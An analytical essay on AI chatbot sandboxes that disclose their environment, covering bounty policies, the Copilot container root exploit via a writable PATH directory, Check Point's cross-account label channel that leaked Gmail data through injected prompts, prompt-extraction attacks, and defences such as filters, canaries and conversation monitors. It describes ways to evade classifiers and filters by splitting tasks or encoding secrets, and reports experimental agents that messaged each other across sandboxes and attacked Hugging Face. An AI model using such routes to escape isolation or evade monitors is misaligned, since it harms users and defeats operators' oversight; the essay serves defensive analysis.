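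Figueroa discovered this policy when he tried to claim a reward through Bugcrowd, a website where companies pay researchers for reporting flaws. He saw a potential payment of $20,000, then read that running code inside the sandbox was out of scope. As he describes the rules, a researcher has to prove an escape, for example by obtaining protected data from the kernel (the core of the operating system) or by running code as an unauthorised user outside the sandbox. OpenAI also tells researchers that they are still inside the sandbox if the system reports the sandbox's own user name or a kernel version from 2016.

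This rule is useful because anyone can apply it and get the same answer. If OpenAI rewarded every surprising listing, it would receive many reports about standard Linux directories, including some the model had made up.

But a bounty rule only determines what a company will pay for, and a flaw outside its scope can still do harm. An OpenAI representative made a broader claim in an email to Dark Reading, saying the company did not consider any of Figueroa's findings a vulnerability or unexpected behaviour. The reliability of that claim depends on how well OpenAI knows what the container holds and what it can reach.

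### The case that it helps attackers

Figueroa's objection concerns reconnaissance, the information-gathering before an attack. He told Dark Reading that it was a matter of time before the leaked details led someone to a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. An attacker could use one to break out of the sandbox. He came across the file system through an error message, and he pointed out that hackers find bugs the same way. He added that the model could help an attacker who got stuck.

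An attacker could use a version number to find published flaws to try. A process list can lead to a program's source code, as it did for the blogger who explored ChatGPT's container in June 2024. The attacker can then search the code for mistakes on their own computer, without sending the operator any further suspicious requests.

Figueroa's view is less settled than his phrase "design flaw" suggests. In his post for 0DIN, he concludes that the sandbox is deliberate and contained, not a security flaw, and he tells bug hunters to look for a way to escape it instead. The two statements are compatible if he means that OpenAI knowingly accepted a design that makes an escape easier to find.

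Real systems have undiscovered flaws, and information gained through reconnaissance can affect how soon an attacker finds one. The standard reply is that a system should be safe even when attackers know how it works. That is good advice about what an operator should rely on, but it does not show that disclosure is harmless.

A rough formula helps to separate the points in dispute. Let q be the probability that the system has a flaw to which the disclosed detail is relevant. Let a₁ be the chance that an attacker finds and uses that flaw with the detail, and a₀ the chance without it. If a successful attack would do damage D, the disclosure adds an expected harm of:

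Δ = q (a₁ − a₀) D

Suppose a customer learns the exact version of the online shop's database software. If there is a 5% chance of a relevant flaw (q), the detail raises the chance of a successful attack from 10% (a₀) to 30% (a₁), and an attack would cost the shop €1 million, then Δ is €10,000. For the database password, q and a₁ are both close to 1 and a₀ is close to 0, so Δ is nearly €1 million. For a detail that anyone can look up, a₁ equals a₀, so Δ is zero. These figures are invented, but OpenAI and Figueroa do disagree about the size of q. OpenAI trusts its isolation, which amounts to believing that q is very small, while Figueroa expects a flaw to turn up.

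### Root access to Copilot's container

A Microsoft case gives some support to both sides. In April 2025, Microsoft added a Python sandbox to Copilot Enterprise, its assistant for companies. *How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025) describes how the Dutch company Eye Security explored the sandbox through the chat window. Copilot usually printed its environment variables on request, though it sometimes explained the command instead of running it. The team then examined the running processes, the file system and the scripts that started the container.

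One of those scripts ran as root. It called a standard program by name without giving its location, so Linux searched a list of directories in order. Copilot had already printed that list among the environment variables. The container's ordinary user could write to a directory near the front of the list, so the team put its own program there under the expected name, and the script ran it as root.

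A security team could reasonably have called this environment variable harmless, since it was just a list of directories. But reading it alongside the startup script revealed a flaw that Microsoft decided to fix. This is good evidence that reconnaissance works as Figueroa says.

The case is also good evidence that a well-isolated container limits the damage. Root access let the team read every part of the container, but Bernard writes that it gained them "absolutely nothing". Root's own folder was empty, the logs held nothing of interest, and Microsoft had patched every known way of breaking out. The container also blocked outgoing network traffic.

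Eye Security reported the flaw on 18 April 2025. Microsoft rated it moderate in severity and closed the case as fixed on 25 July. Only flaws rated important or critical qualified for a reward, so the team received an acknowledgement on a web page and no money. Techzine's *Critical vulnerability discovered in Copilot Enterprise* reports, despite its headline, that Microsoft considered the risk medium.

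Under OpenAI's rule as Figueroa describes it, root access inside the container would not count as a vulnerability, because the researchers never left the container. Microsoft, which bases its Copilot bounties (normally $100 to $30,000) on severity and impact, counted it as a minor vulnerability. The practical difference is smaller than it looks, since neither company would have paid a bounty. But unlike a yes-or-no rule, a graded scale lets a company classify a flaw as real but harmless so far, and gives it a reason to fix the flaw.

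Such a flaw may not stay harmless, because root access that is useless on its own becomes useful once an attacker finds a way out of the container. In 2026, Rubrik Zero Labs reported a full escape from Copilot's sandbox that used root access inside the container as one step, and the flaw received a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

### ChatGPT's shared package service

On 8 September 2026, the security company Check Point reported a different kind of failure in ChatGPT. ChatGPT's containers had no direct connection to the internet, and containers belonging to different accounts could not contact one another. But they could all reach one internal service for installing packages, which ran on JFrog's Artifactory.

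Artifactory also lets users attach short text labels to stored items. According to ilSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, the credentials available in each container could be used to change some of these labels as well as to fetch packages. Code in one account's container could therefore write a label that code in another account's container could read, which the researchers confirmed with two accounts. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that data too long for one label could be split across several, so the labels worked like a clipboard shared between containers that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

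The shared labels let an attacker pass instructions to someone else's ChatGPT session and collect the results. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and delivered it to the attacker's session, while the victim saw only the answer to their ordinary question.

The attack only worked if the attacker first got an instruction into the victim's session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to do this: a prompt the victim pasted in, a shared conversation, or a customised version of ChatGPT. ilSoftware.it stresses that nobody could read an account's mail just by naming the account. The amount of data at risk also depended on which services the victim had connected. Someone who had connected none could have their conversation and any uploaded files exposed, while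 someone who had connected Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub could have much more exposed.

OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the package service, and eSecurity Planet reports that the channel had stopped working by the time Check Point completed its report.

This case counts against the view that only an escape is a vulnerability, because email passed from one customer to another even though the attacker's code never left its container. The check on user name and kernel version would have shown the code inside the container throughout. OpenAI closed the route anyway, which suggests that it doesn't apply its bounty wording as literally as Figueroa's summary might imply. The case counts even more strongly against the other half of the by-design position, that the container holds nothing secret. The container held credentials that let anyone who could run code there write to a service that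 every other container could read.

The case supports Figueroa less clearly than it seems to. An attacker did need to know about the package service, but *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (Willison, 2026) had publicly described such services more than seven months earlier. Training ChatGPT never to mention the service would therefore have hidden very little. The mistake was in what the credentials permitted. In the formula, the disclosure hardly changed the attacker's chances (a₁ − a₀), while q turned out to be 1.

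The coverage of Check Point's work doesn't identify the account its researchers used, which may not have been the "reader" account Willison found in January. Still, the case is a good reason not to infer an account's permissions from its name.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a hidden route from ChatGPT's supposedly isolated container to the public internet. A single malicious prompt could leak a user's messages and uploaded files by abusing DNS, the system that translates website names into numeric addresses. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations*.

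Two such gaps in one year weaken the assumption that q is very small. A defender of OpenAI's policy could answer that the policy worked, because researchers who were free to explore the container found both gaps and OpenAI closed them. That seems a fair defense of allowing exploration, but it doesn't support the claim that there was nothing to find.

A shared package service also played a part in an incident that OpenAI described in August 2026, in which its experimental agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to ilSoftware.it, agents in separate sandboxes left messages for one another by writing files to an Artifactory service during an internal security test. They later got the service to make internet requests for them. The agents exploited different flaws, and the test didn't involve ChatGPT customers. In both cases, though, a service that many isolated environments could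 reach had connected them to one another.

### Files inside custom GPTs

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions and files, and that other people can use. The code tool can access those files, so the question of whether disclosure is a vulnerability applies to them as well as to the rest of the container, except that they don't belong to OpenAI.

Figueroa asked 0DIN's own GPT, which helps researchers with security reports, for its instructions, and it revealed them. He also had it pack its files into an archive that he could download. He first thought this was a bug, then learned that OpenAI allows it. He says the policy reflects a commitment to transparency and lets people see how a GPT works and learn from it.

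OpenAI's statements sound more like a warning. The representative who wrote to Dark Reading pointed to documentation in which OpenAI tells builders to leave out anything they don't want users to know. The page where builders upload files also has a notice that users can download those files when the code tool is on.

When ChatGPT lists its standard directories, any loss falls on OpenAI, which has decided that this disclosure is acceptable. With a custom GPT, the loss falls on the builder instead, and it can extend to the builder's clients. A consultant might upload a client's price list for the GPT to answer questions about, and a competitor could then download the whole list. The client would have had no warning of this risk, even though OpenAI had warned the consultant.

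Figueroa says that people have put confidential company data into custom GPTs believing nobody else could get it, and that the risk isn't clear enough to them. He gives no figures, but there are millions of custom GPTs, so even a small proportion of careless builders would cause many leaks. It seems right to say that OpenAI's product works as documented and that a builder who uploaded confidential data still has a security problem. The builder can fix it by removing the file, without waiting for OpenAI.

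Shared conversations carry a similar risk. Figueroa found that the recipient of a shared conversation could, using a different account, open a file stored in the container. The person who shared it may well think they are sharing only the text.

### A scale of severity

These cases suggest a rough scale for reports that a chatbot has disclosed something about its environment.

| Step | Example | What it gives the person who asked | Who loses |
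|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Generic system facts | The Linux and Python versions in Claude's container | Very little, and often public already | Usually nobody |
| 2. Internal names and versions | The name of the shop's database server | A better idea of where to look next | The operator, if there is a flaw to find |
| 3. Proprietary code or documents | The support procedures that Quarkslab's testers extracted; files in a custom GPT | Something to copy, or to search for mistakes | Whoever owns the material |
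| 4. Credentials | The shop's database password | Whatever the credential permits | Whoever owns the account or the data behind it |
| 5. Other users' data | The email data in Check Point's demonstration | The data itself | The users |

The first two steps matter mainly because of what they might lead to, so ignoring them is easiest to justify when the operator has good isolation and the facts are easy to find elsewhere. Step 3 can cause a loss even if no attack follows, and at step 5 the harm has already happened.

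Disclosures at step 4 vary the most in severity. In February 2023, Willison (2023) described someone using prompt injection to read the secret OpenAI key of a very well-known application built on GPT-3. The attack worked because the application executed parts of the model's output as code. Such a key lets its holder use OpenAI's models on the owner's account, without combining clues or finding a second flaw. A password that can only download public packages also belongs to step 4, but it may be useless to an attacker.

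The sequence of steps is therefore a starting point, and an operator may have good reason to depart from it. Disclosing a confidential contract at step 3 can do more damage than disclosing a weak credential at step 4. The amount disclosed also matters, because leaking one customer's order does less harm than leaking the whole database.

Existing catalogues of security problems cover most of these steps, though none was written as a scale for chatbots. CWE, MITRE's list of common software weaknesses, has an entry (CWE-497) for exposing sensitive system information to people who shouldn't have it, which fits step 2 and parts of step 3. Another (CWE-526) covers storing secrets unencrypted in environment variables. The shop already has that weakness, whether or not a customer asks about it. In OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, the closest entry is sensitive information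 disclosure. In a separate entry on system prompt leakage, OWASP takes a view close to OpenAI's, advising developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret and locating the real risk in what they put there.

Third-party severity labels are a poor substitute for examining what the attacker could reach. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026), an automated entry on Check Point's report, rates the issue "high". That seems reasonable, but the rating came from a simple heuristic with a stated confidence of 0.3. The entry also describes the issue as having no confirmed fix, although OpenAI had retired the service.

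### What a value unlocks

OpenAI and Figueroa could probably agree that a disclosed value is harmless if it gives access to nothing and harmful if it gives access to strangers' email. Cases between these extremes are harder, because somebody has to judge what a particular password, address or file makes possible. The by-design position assumes that the operator can judge this correctly in advance, while Figueroa's assumes that the operator will sometimes get it wrong and that an outsider will notice first.

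Outsiders can notice before the operator that a credential allows more than intended, because the operator usually knows what it was created for, while someone who finds it in a chat can only try it. OpenAI presumably thought of the credentials in its containers as a way to fetch packages. Check Point's researchers tried using them to write data, and it worked.

A credential's permissions also depend on settings in another system, which can change while the credential stays the same. Suppose the shop's container holds a password for the package mirror that can only download public packages, and security reviewers mark it as harmless. A month later, a developer turns on uploads so that colleagues can share their own packages, and the old password turns out to allow uploads too. A customer who gets the password from the chatbot could now replace a package that the shop's containers install,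 even though the chatbot hasn't changed and the password is still listed as harmless in the review.

To settle the matter, a developer can test each value that code in the container can read, using it from inside the container to see whether it allows reading, writing or deleting. If several containers share a service, the developer should also check whether one container can see what another has written. If a value gives no access, the operator is right to close the report as intended behaviour, at least until someone changes the permissions. Most reports about step 1 will end this way, and many about step 2.

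An honest outsider often can't test whether a password revealed by a chatbot works, because trying it on a live system may damage other people's data. Microsoft, for one, tells researchers to avoid harming customers' data and privacy. A careful researcher will therefore stop once the password appears in the chat and report it without knowing whether it matters. An attacker will try the password, so if the operator dismisses the report because the container was never supposed to hold anything secret, the attacker may be the only person who learns what the password gives access to.

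## Defences that act on the conversation

An operator who can't be sure what a password or address gives access to has good reason to keep it out of the assistant's replies. Defences that act on the conversation try to do this by instructing or training the model to refuse, checking the text going in or out, or limiting how often someone can ask. None of them changes what code in the container can read, so each one works only if it catches the request or the reply. The table gives examples of what each would probably stop and miss in the online shop.

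| Defence | What it inspects | Would probably stop | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy instruction | Everything in the model's context | A direct question about the database server | An order lookup that fails with the server's name in the error |
| Training to rank instructions | Everything in the model's context | An order to ignore the shop's rules | A request that doesn't seem to conflict with the rules |
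| Input classifier | The customer's message | A well-known extraction phrase | A harmless question with a sensitive answer |
| Output filter | The finished reply | The database password in plain text | The same password in an altered form |
| Marker string | The finished reply | A full list of environment variables | One variable quoted alone |
| Conversation monitor | All the messages so far | A gradual move from orders to directories | Questions spread over several accounts |
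| Limit on attempts | The number of refused requests | Hundreds of rewordings | A request that works the first time |

### Secrecy instructions in the system prompt

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the system prompt, like the shop's rule against discussing internal systems. Most of the evidence on such rules comes from attempts to extract the system prompt itself. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that chooses among 28 extraction strategies and learns which ones work on each model. They gave four leading models of the time system prompts with known text, then scored how close in meaning the agent's extracts were to the originals, with 1 for a perfect match. The average score was 0.72 without protection and 0.68 with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt. A long instruction that described the known attacks and how to respond to them lowered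 the average to 0.59.

System prompts have a lot in common, so even a generic guess would score well above zero. These scores therefore don't mean that the agent recovered 59% of the text. But the small gap between the first two figures suggests that a simple rule does little to stop an attacker who changes approach after a refusal.

Such a rule works better against attackers who don't adapt to it. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that every attack it tested became much less effective once the system prompt included such an instruction. None of those attacks was designed to get around a defence. The shop's rule therefore probably stops customers who try a trick they have read about, with almost no inconvenience to anyone else.

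Some system instructions can fail even against direct questions. To build a test set, *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) started with 80 newly written system instructions containing sensitive details. Only 46 of them led every model to refuse direct requests consistently.

A rule can also leak the information it is meant to protect. In a transcript from *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), MiniMax-M1 refuses to repeat its system message because that would expose a secret code, but quotes the code in its explanation. The shop's rule should therefore refer to "internal systems" without naming the server.

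### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to put the operator's instructions above the user's. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed this, ranking the system message first, the user's message second and tool output last. According to *Who is In Charge?* (2025), Wallace's team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on invented conflicts between these levels, and it became better at following the order. OpenAI later added a level for application developers, just above the user.

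Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy in terms of sets of acceptable replies. Let B be the set of replies that satisfy the shop's instructions, and C the set that satisfy the customer's request. The model should choose a reply from B ∩ C if there is one, and otherwise from B.

Under this definition, a customer who asks for her order as raw JSON creates no conflict, because the model can write valid JSON that contains only a delivery date. A model that applied the hierarchy perfectly would do this if the shop's instructions ruled out raw tool data. In practice, the model has to detect that its reply would break a rule even though the question didn't mention anything forbidden, and the assistant that Quarkslab tested failed to do so.

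Later work has tried to make models better at recognising conflicts between the system prompt and the user's request. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains a model to reason about how the two relate before it answers. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA had no examples in which the system prompt and the user set different goals, rather than different constraints on the same task. Adding such examples improved two small models on tasks they hadn't trained on.

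Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, provide the best evidence on how much this training helps against human attackers. They trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, while another model kept generating new attacks and a short program graded each answer. They then paid 127 people to attack the original and trained models. Those who succeeded at a task shared a bounty, usually $510. The testers could refine their attacks after each reply. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and, despite making more attempts per task, 11.7% against the trained one.

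The training lowered GPT-5-Mini's win rate against an older OpenAI model on typical ChatGPT questions from 71% to 66%. The training set included harmless requests that looked forbidden. Without them, the model's helpfulness score on safety tests was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

An attack success rate of 11.7% is still too high for the shop to rely on this defence to protect a password. Trained models also don't always follow the order of priority among instructions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes cases where a model internally gives the user's request more weight than the system instruction that should override it.

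### Defences that trust the user

Many published defences against prompt injection do little for the shop because they protect the user from indirect injection. They help the model distinguish the user's request from untrusted content, such as a web page. Prompt sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after that content so that the model still follows it. This doesn't help when a customer asks for the server's name, because it repeats the very request the shop wants the model to refuse.

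Marking text as untrusted doesn't hide protected information from the model either. *AgentSecBench* (2026) classes delimiters among the defences that leave it in the input. Such marking could still help against attacks like the one Tom's Hardware reproduced, in which instructions on a web page made ChatGPT send away the user's files.

Even for that purpose, many of these defences are weaker than their original tests suggested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and other methods, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Prompt sandwiching and a similar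 method, spotlighting, let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

The automated attackers had large computing budgets and sometimes received a detector's confidence score, which a customer of the shop would not see. A customer without these advantages might still succeed, because the human participants often had little information and beat every defence they faced. On a selected set of scenarios, the humans collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for automated search.

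### Checking the customer's message

An input classifier is a separate program, often a small language model, that checks each message before the assistant receives it. The one in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) scores each message from 0 to 1 by how much it resembles an attempt to extract the system prompt. It works well on simple attempts in a single message but less well against attackers who adapt over several turns.

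Splitting up a request makes such a classifier much less effective. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) divided 253 harmful tasks into an average of six subtasks each and showed the subtasks one at a time to three models built to detect unsafe content. The models labelled about 97% of the subtasks harmless. If each subtask had an independent 3% chance of raising an alarm, a six-part task would raise at least one alarm only 17% of the time (1 − 0.97⁶).

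Nasr and colleagues also tested four classifiers designed to detect injections. Their automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful messages weren't obviously harmful, so a classifier strict enough to block them would also have blocked many ordinary ones. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers.

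A classifier can block the shop's customers when their wording happens to resemble an attack. Someone who writes "ignore my previous message, I've found the order number" is using almost the same words as a well-known injection. Blocking her doesn't protect the shop, and the classifier would still pass the harmless question about an order history that won't load.

### Checking the reply

An output filter checks the assistant's reply before the user receives it. The shop's filter could look for known secrets such as the database password, patterns such as file paths and internal addresses, and field names that appear only in raw tool data. El Yadini claims that filtering the output is the only fix that keeps working. The claim has some merit, because a filter that rejects internal field names would block raw tool data however the customer worded the request.

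The best evidence for filtering a chatbot's replies comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). A filter that searched replies for known secret values let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the study eventually failed. The paper attributes this partly to the filter being independent of the model, which means it can still block a secret that an attacker has persuaded the model to reveal. The filter also only has to match a short, fixed list of values, whereas an input classifier has to anticipate every possible way of asking for them.

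But an exact-text filter can fail if the text changes form. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested this with an agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that attackers tried to trick into sending out a secret value. A filter for the exact value lowered their success rate only from 56.7% to 50.0% of trials, because the agent could encode the value first. An improved filter decoded and blocked values in the encodings its designers had expected, but it always missed an encoding they had not planned for. The two studies are consistent if few of the 15,000 attacks changed the form of the secret.

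A filter also can't list every description of a fact. If the shop's assistant says that its database is the one with the elephant logo, it has identified PostgreSQL without naming it. A filter that checks each reply separately also can't catch a disclosure spread over several replies. *The Framing Gap* suggests marking a secret where it enters the context and blocking any output derived from it, whatever the form. This is hard with a language model because each word it writes can depend on everything in its context. A strict version of the rule would block every reply after the secret appeared.

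*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes PromptKeeper, which uses a hypothesis test to decide whether a reply contains information from the system prompt. The test doesn't depend on an exact match and can help with longer texts, but a server name or version number may be too short for it to detect reliably.

El Yadini's claim is therefore too strong. Output filtering looks like the best of these defences for known secrets and raw tool data, if it covers files, emails and response metadata as well as chat replies. But it doesn't reliably catch paraphrases or scattered clues, and it isn't the only fix. If the order tool gave the model only a delivery date, a request for raw JSON would expose no internal data.

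How much the filter affects ordinary users depends on the product. The shop's customers rarely need a file path, so blocking paths would cause few problems. The same filter would make a coding assistant almost unusable. The application also has to hold back at least part of each reply until the filter has checked it, which makes the chat feel slower.

### Planted marker strings

A marker string, or canary, is a random string that an operator plants among protected data. The file name that helps the shop recognise genuine listings is one example. If a filter finds the marker string in a reply, some of the protected data has probably leaked.

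However, the data can leak without the marker. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested two security tools, Vigil and Rebuff, which by default put a marker at the start of the system prompt. The attacks extracted the instructions but not the marker, so the tools reported nothing. The researchers suspected that, with Rebuff, the model didn't treat the marker as part of its instructions. They changed the prompt to say that the marker was part of them, but the model still sometimes repeated the instructions without it. They also suggest a simpler check, searching the reply for the instructions themselves.

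For the shop, a marker would work best in places that people tend to copy in bulk. A made-up environment variable, for example, would appear in a full list of variables but not in the answer to a question about one variable. A marker doesn't affect ordinary customers, so it is worth having even if it catches only careless attackers.

### Monitors that read the whole conversation

A conversation monitor judges each message in light of the earlier ones. The simplest way to build one is to give an existing safety classifier the full history. *TRACE* (2026) gives Llama Guard 3 this history and instructs it to consider how the requests are changing and what they are building towards. If the monitor flags a reply, the software replaces it with a generic refusal.

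*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In 582 of the transcripts, a user split a harmful task into between three and thirteen harmless-looking requests. Each monitor gave messages a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and the researchers set the alarm threshold so that no more than 10% of harmless conversations triggered it. The first alarm counted as well timed if it fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the user's overall goal. These are the results for four monitors built on Google's Gemma 4 model.

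| What the monitor judged | Split-up attacks flagged | First alarm well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for the intent behind the tasks | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for the assistant's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Passages quoted from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

The last column uses the threshold that gave the best timing, which may differ from the one used for the middle column. Adding the history clearly helped, but most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often during harmless preparation. Early alarms could help the shop act before anything leaks, but they would also interrupt some customers who had done nothing wrong.

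Most of the models tested as monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the assistant refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the assistant did no harm, but an operator looking for people probing its system might find them useful.

The results probably overstate how well monitors would detect environment disclosures. One Gemma model wrote the agent's side of all the transcripts and simulated the tools, and no attacker in the main tests tried to evade the monitor. The attacks also ended in a recognisable harmful action, such as emailing stolen passwords, but someone who pieces together the shop's configuration in their own notes may never ask the assistant to take such an action.

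Giving a monitor more of the conversation history may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite a study by Hills and colleagues in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that only received more history missed it, while one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a similar record for conversations, covering changes of subject, accumulated disclosures and weakening refusals. The shop's version could list the components the assistant has already mentioned to a customer, which would address incremental disclosure more directly than a general judgement of intent. However, it would have to recognise those components in paraphrased replies, and it would lose track of an attacker who changed accounts.

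Monitors can add protection to a model that already ranks instructions well. When Guo and colleagues had a second copy of their trained model check each reply against the whole conversation, the testers' success rate fell from 11.7% to 7.1%. On fixed sets of attacks, though, adding various checks to the trained model helped only slightly and made it noticeably less useful. Each check also needs another model call, and customers may reasonably object to a system that assesses everything they write for bad intent.

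### Fifty probing conversations in 100,000

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if few people are probing the system. Suppose the shop has 100,000 conversations a month, and in 50 of them someone is trying to get details of its environment. The monitor detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 45 true alarms (0.9 × 50) and about 1,000 false ones (0.01 × 99,950), so the share of alarms that are real is:

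45 / (45 + 999.5) ≈ 4.3%

Changing the false-alarm rate makes a large difference.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 9,995 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 45 | about 1,000 | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 45 | about 100 | 31% |

The first rate is the limit that Pramod and colleagues set. The last is similar to the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which sets its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The table overstates how well the stricter settings perform, because a monitor that raises fewer false alarms usually misses more attacks.

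The assumption that only 0.05% of conversations involve probing matters just as much. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports a harassment rate of 0.88% in the chatbot traffic it studied. If probing were that common, the same monitor with 1% false alarms would be right about 44% of the conversations it flagged. To judge a monitor, an operator therefore needs an estimate of how common probing is in its own traffic as well as the monitor's published accuracy.

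If 4.3% of flagged customers are probing the chatbot, the shop would flag about 22 innocent customers for every one who is. It shouldn't close accounts or accuse anyone because of a flag alone. It could reasonably take steps that an honest customer would hardly notice, such as replacing detailed errors with general ones for the rest of the chat or passing the customer to staff. Reading every flagged conversation would take staff about 35 hours a month at two minutes each.

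A second check can narrow the list of alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about 40 true alarms and 10 false ones would pass both, so 80% of the remaining alarms would be real. The actual improvement would be smaller, because two models reading the same conversation tend to make the same mistakes. Looking for a marker string in the reply is a better second check because it doesn't require judging the customer's intent.

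Ending a flagged chat is worthwhile only if the average probing conversation would cost the shop more than 22 times as much as wrongly ending an ordinary one. If wrongly ending a chat costs €5, the threshold is about €110. A shop that could lose its customer database in one conversation might easily exceed that threshold, but it would be better off removing the password from the container than cutting off a thousand customers a month.

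### Limits on repeated attempts

Quarkslab's testers got their first leak on attempt 131, and a limit on refused requests might have stopped them long before that. In tests by Guo and colleagues, about 1.5% of attempts succeeded against the original GPT-5-Mini, and 0.2% against the trained model with a monitor. If attempts were independent, a limit of ten refusals would keep an attacker's chance of success to about 14% against the original model and 2% against the trained and monitored one. A limit is therefore more useful when combined with a model that is already hard to persuade.

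A defence that acts only after several turns does nothing against a request that works on the first. Zheng and colleagues report that 85% of the 41 models they tested gave up a description of their system prompt on the first attempt. That figure probably overstates the problem, because they counted an extraction as successful if repeated answers agreed, and 68% of the extracts contained only a basic identity and generic guidelines. A model could give such answers consistently without revealing anything an operator had written.

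Varying the requests seems to matter more than making more of them. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known system prompt, an agent that made a plain request each time scored about 0.80 whether it had three attempts or ten. Zheng and colleagues' adaptive agent improved from 0.76 with three attempts to 0.89 with ten, so a limit of three would have removed its advantage.

The shop should count refused or flagged requests instead of messages, since an honest customer may send dozens of messages about a missing parcel. But the count would stop rising once an attacker found wording that the assistant accepted. The shop would also have to count across conversations and ideally across accounts. If customers can chat without logging in, an attacker may be able to reset the count by opening a new browser window, and blocking by network address could lock out everyone in the same office.

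### Uniform refusals

If a chatbot refuses in the same words whether or not a file, variable or service exists, an attacker can't take the refusal as confirmation that it does. One secrecy instruction in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) requires the model to answer any question about its instructions with only "I can't assist with that request." A fixed reply also makes the model less likely to add an explanation like MiniMax-M1's, which revealed the secret code.

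A model may still add to the refusal sentence or use it inconsistently, so it is safer for the application to send it. The application should also decide to refuse before any tool looks for the file or service. If a tool searches first, the reply may take longer when the file or service exists, and a customer could infer from the delay that it does.

The same approach applies to the shop's ordinary business. If a customer enters an order number that belongs to someone else or doesn't exist, the assistant can say in either case that it finds no order with that number on her account. This protects other customers' orders, but a customer who ordered under an old email address gets no hint about what went wrong.

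Uniform error messages have a similar drawback. If every failure produces the same apology, a customer can't tell whether to correct her order number or wait for the database to recover. The shop can reduce the problem by adding a random reference number to each message and logging the details for its staff. The customer can quote the number when she asks for help, but she has to contact a person for an answer the chatbot could have given her.

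Uniform refusals would harm a coding assistant much more, because its users often need to know whether a file is missing or they lack permission to open it. Its operator could keep detailed replies for users' own project files and give the uniform refusal for everything else.

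## Defences that act on the application and its environment

The shop can protect its database password by taking it out of the container, without controlling anything the assistant writes. The design rule for defences of this kind is to assume that the user can read anything the assistant's code can read or fetch. In the shop's present container, this includes the scripts, the environment variables and, because the password opens the database, every customer's orders.

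An operator can extend the rule to the rest of the application. Let E be everything that code in the container can read or fetch, M the text in the model's context, and B the data that the application sends to the user's browser. If U is what this user is entitled to see, the exposed information is everything in E, M or B that isn't in U:

X = (E ∪ M ∪ B) \ U

The operator's task is to remove everything harmful from X. Changing the container shrinks E, and changing the application shrinks M and B. The wording of the user's request isn't in the formula, so an attacker can't enlarge X by rephrasing a question.

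The rule is pessimistic, since most customers will never look for any of this, but it agrees with David C's advice to judge the damage as if the attacker had direct access to the tools. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, argues from three security disclosures of 2026 that the harm depended on what the AI agent could reach. Three cases chosen by a vendor are thin evidence, but Eye Security's experience with Copilot supports the same conclusion. Its team had full control of a container but gained nothing from it because the container was empty.

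### Leaks that nobody asked for

The rule also covers secrets that leak when no one is trying to get them. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's environment variables instead and exposed working passwords. According to its later output, the assistant had leaked passwords for live systems and tokens for human-resources software after reading entire configuration files in 10 sessions.

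The tool's logs would be better evidence than this admission, but the behaviour is plausible because a program that has lost its settings file might look for the settings in the environment variables. A monitor that searches conversations for hostile intent would have found none here, because the user only wanted a code review.

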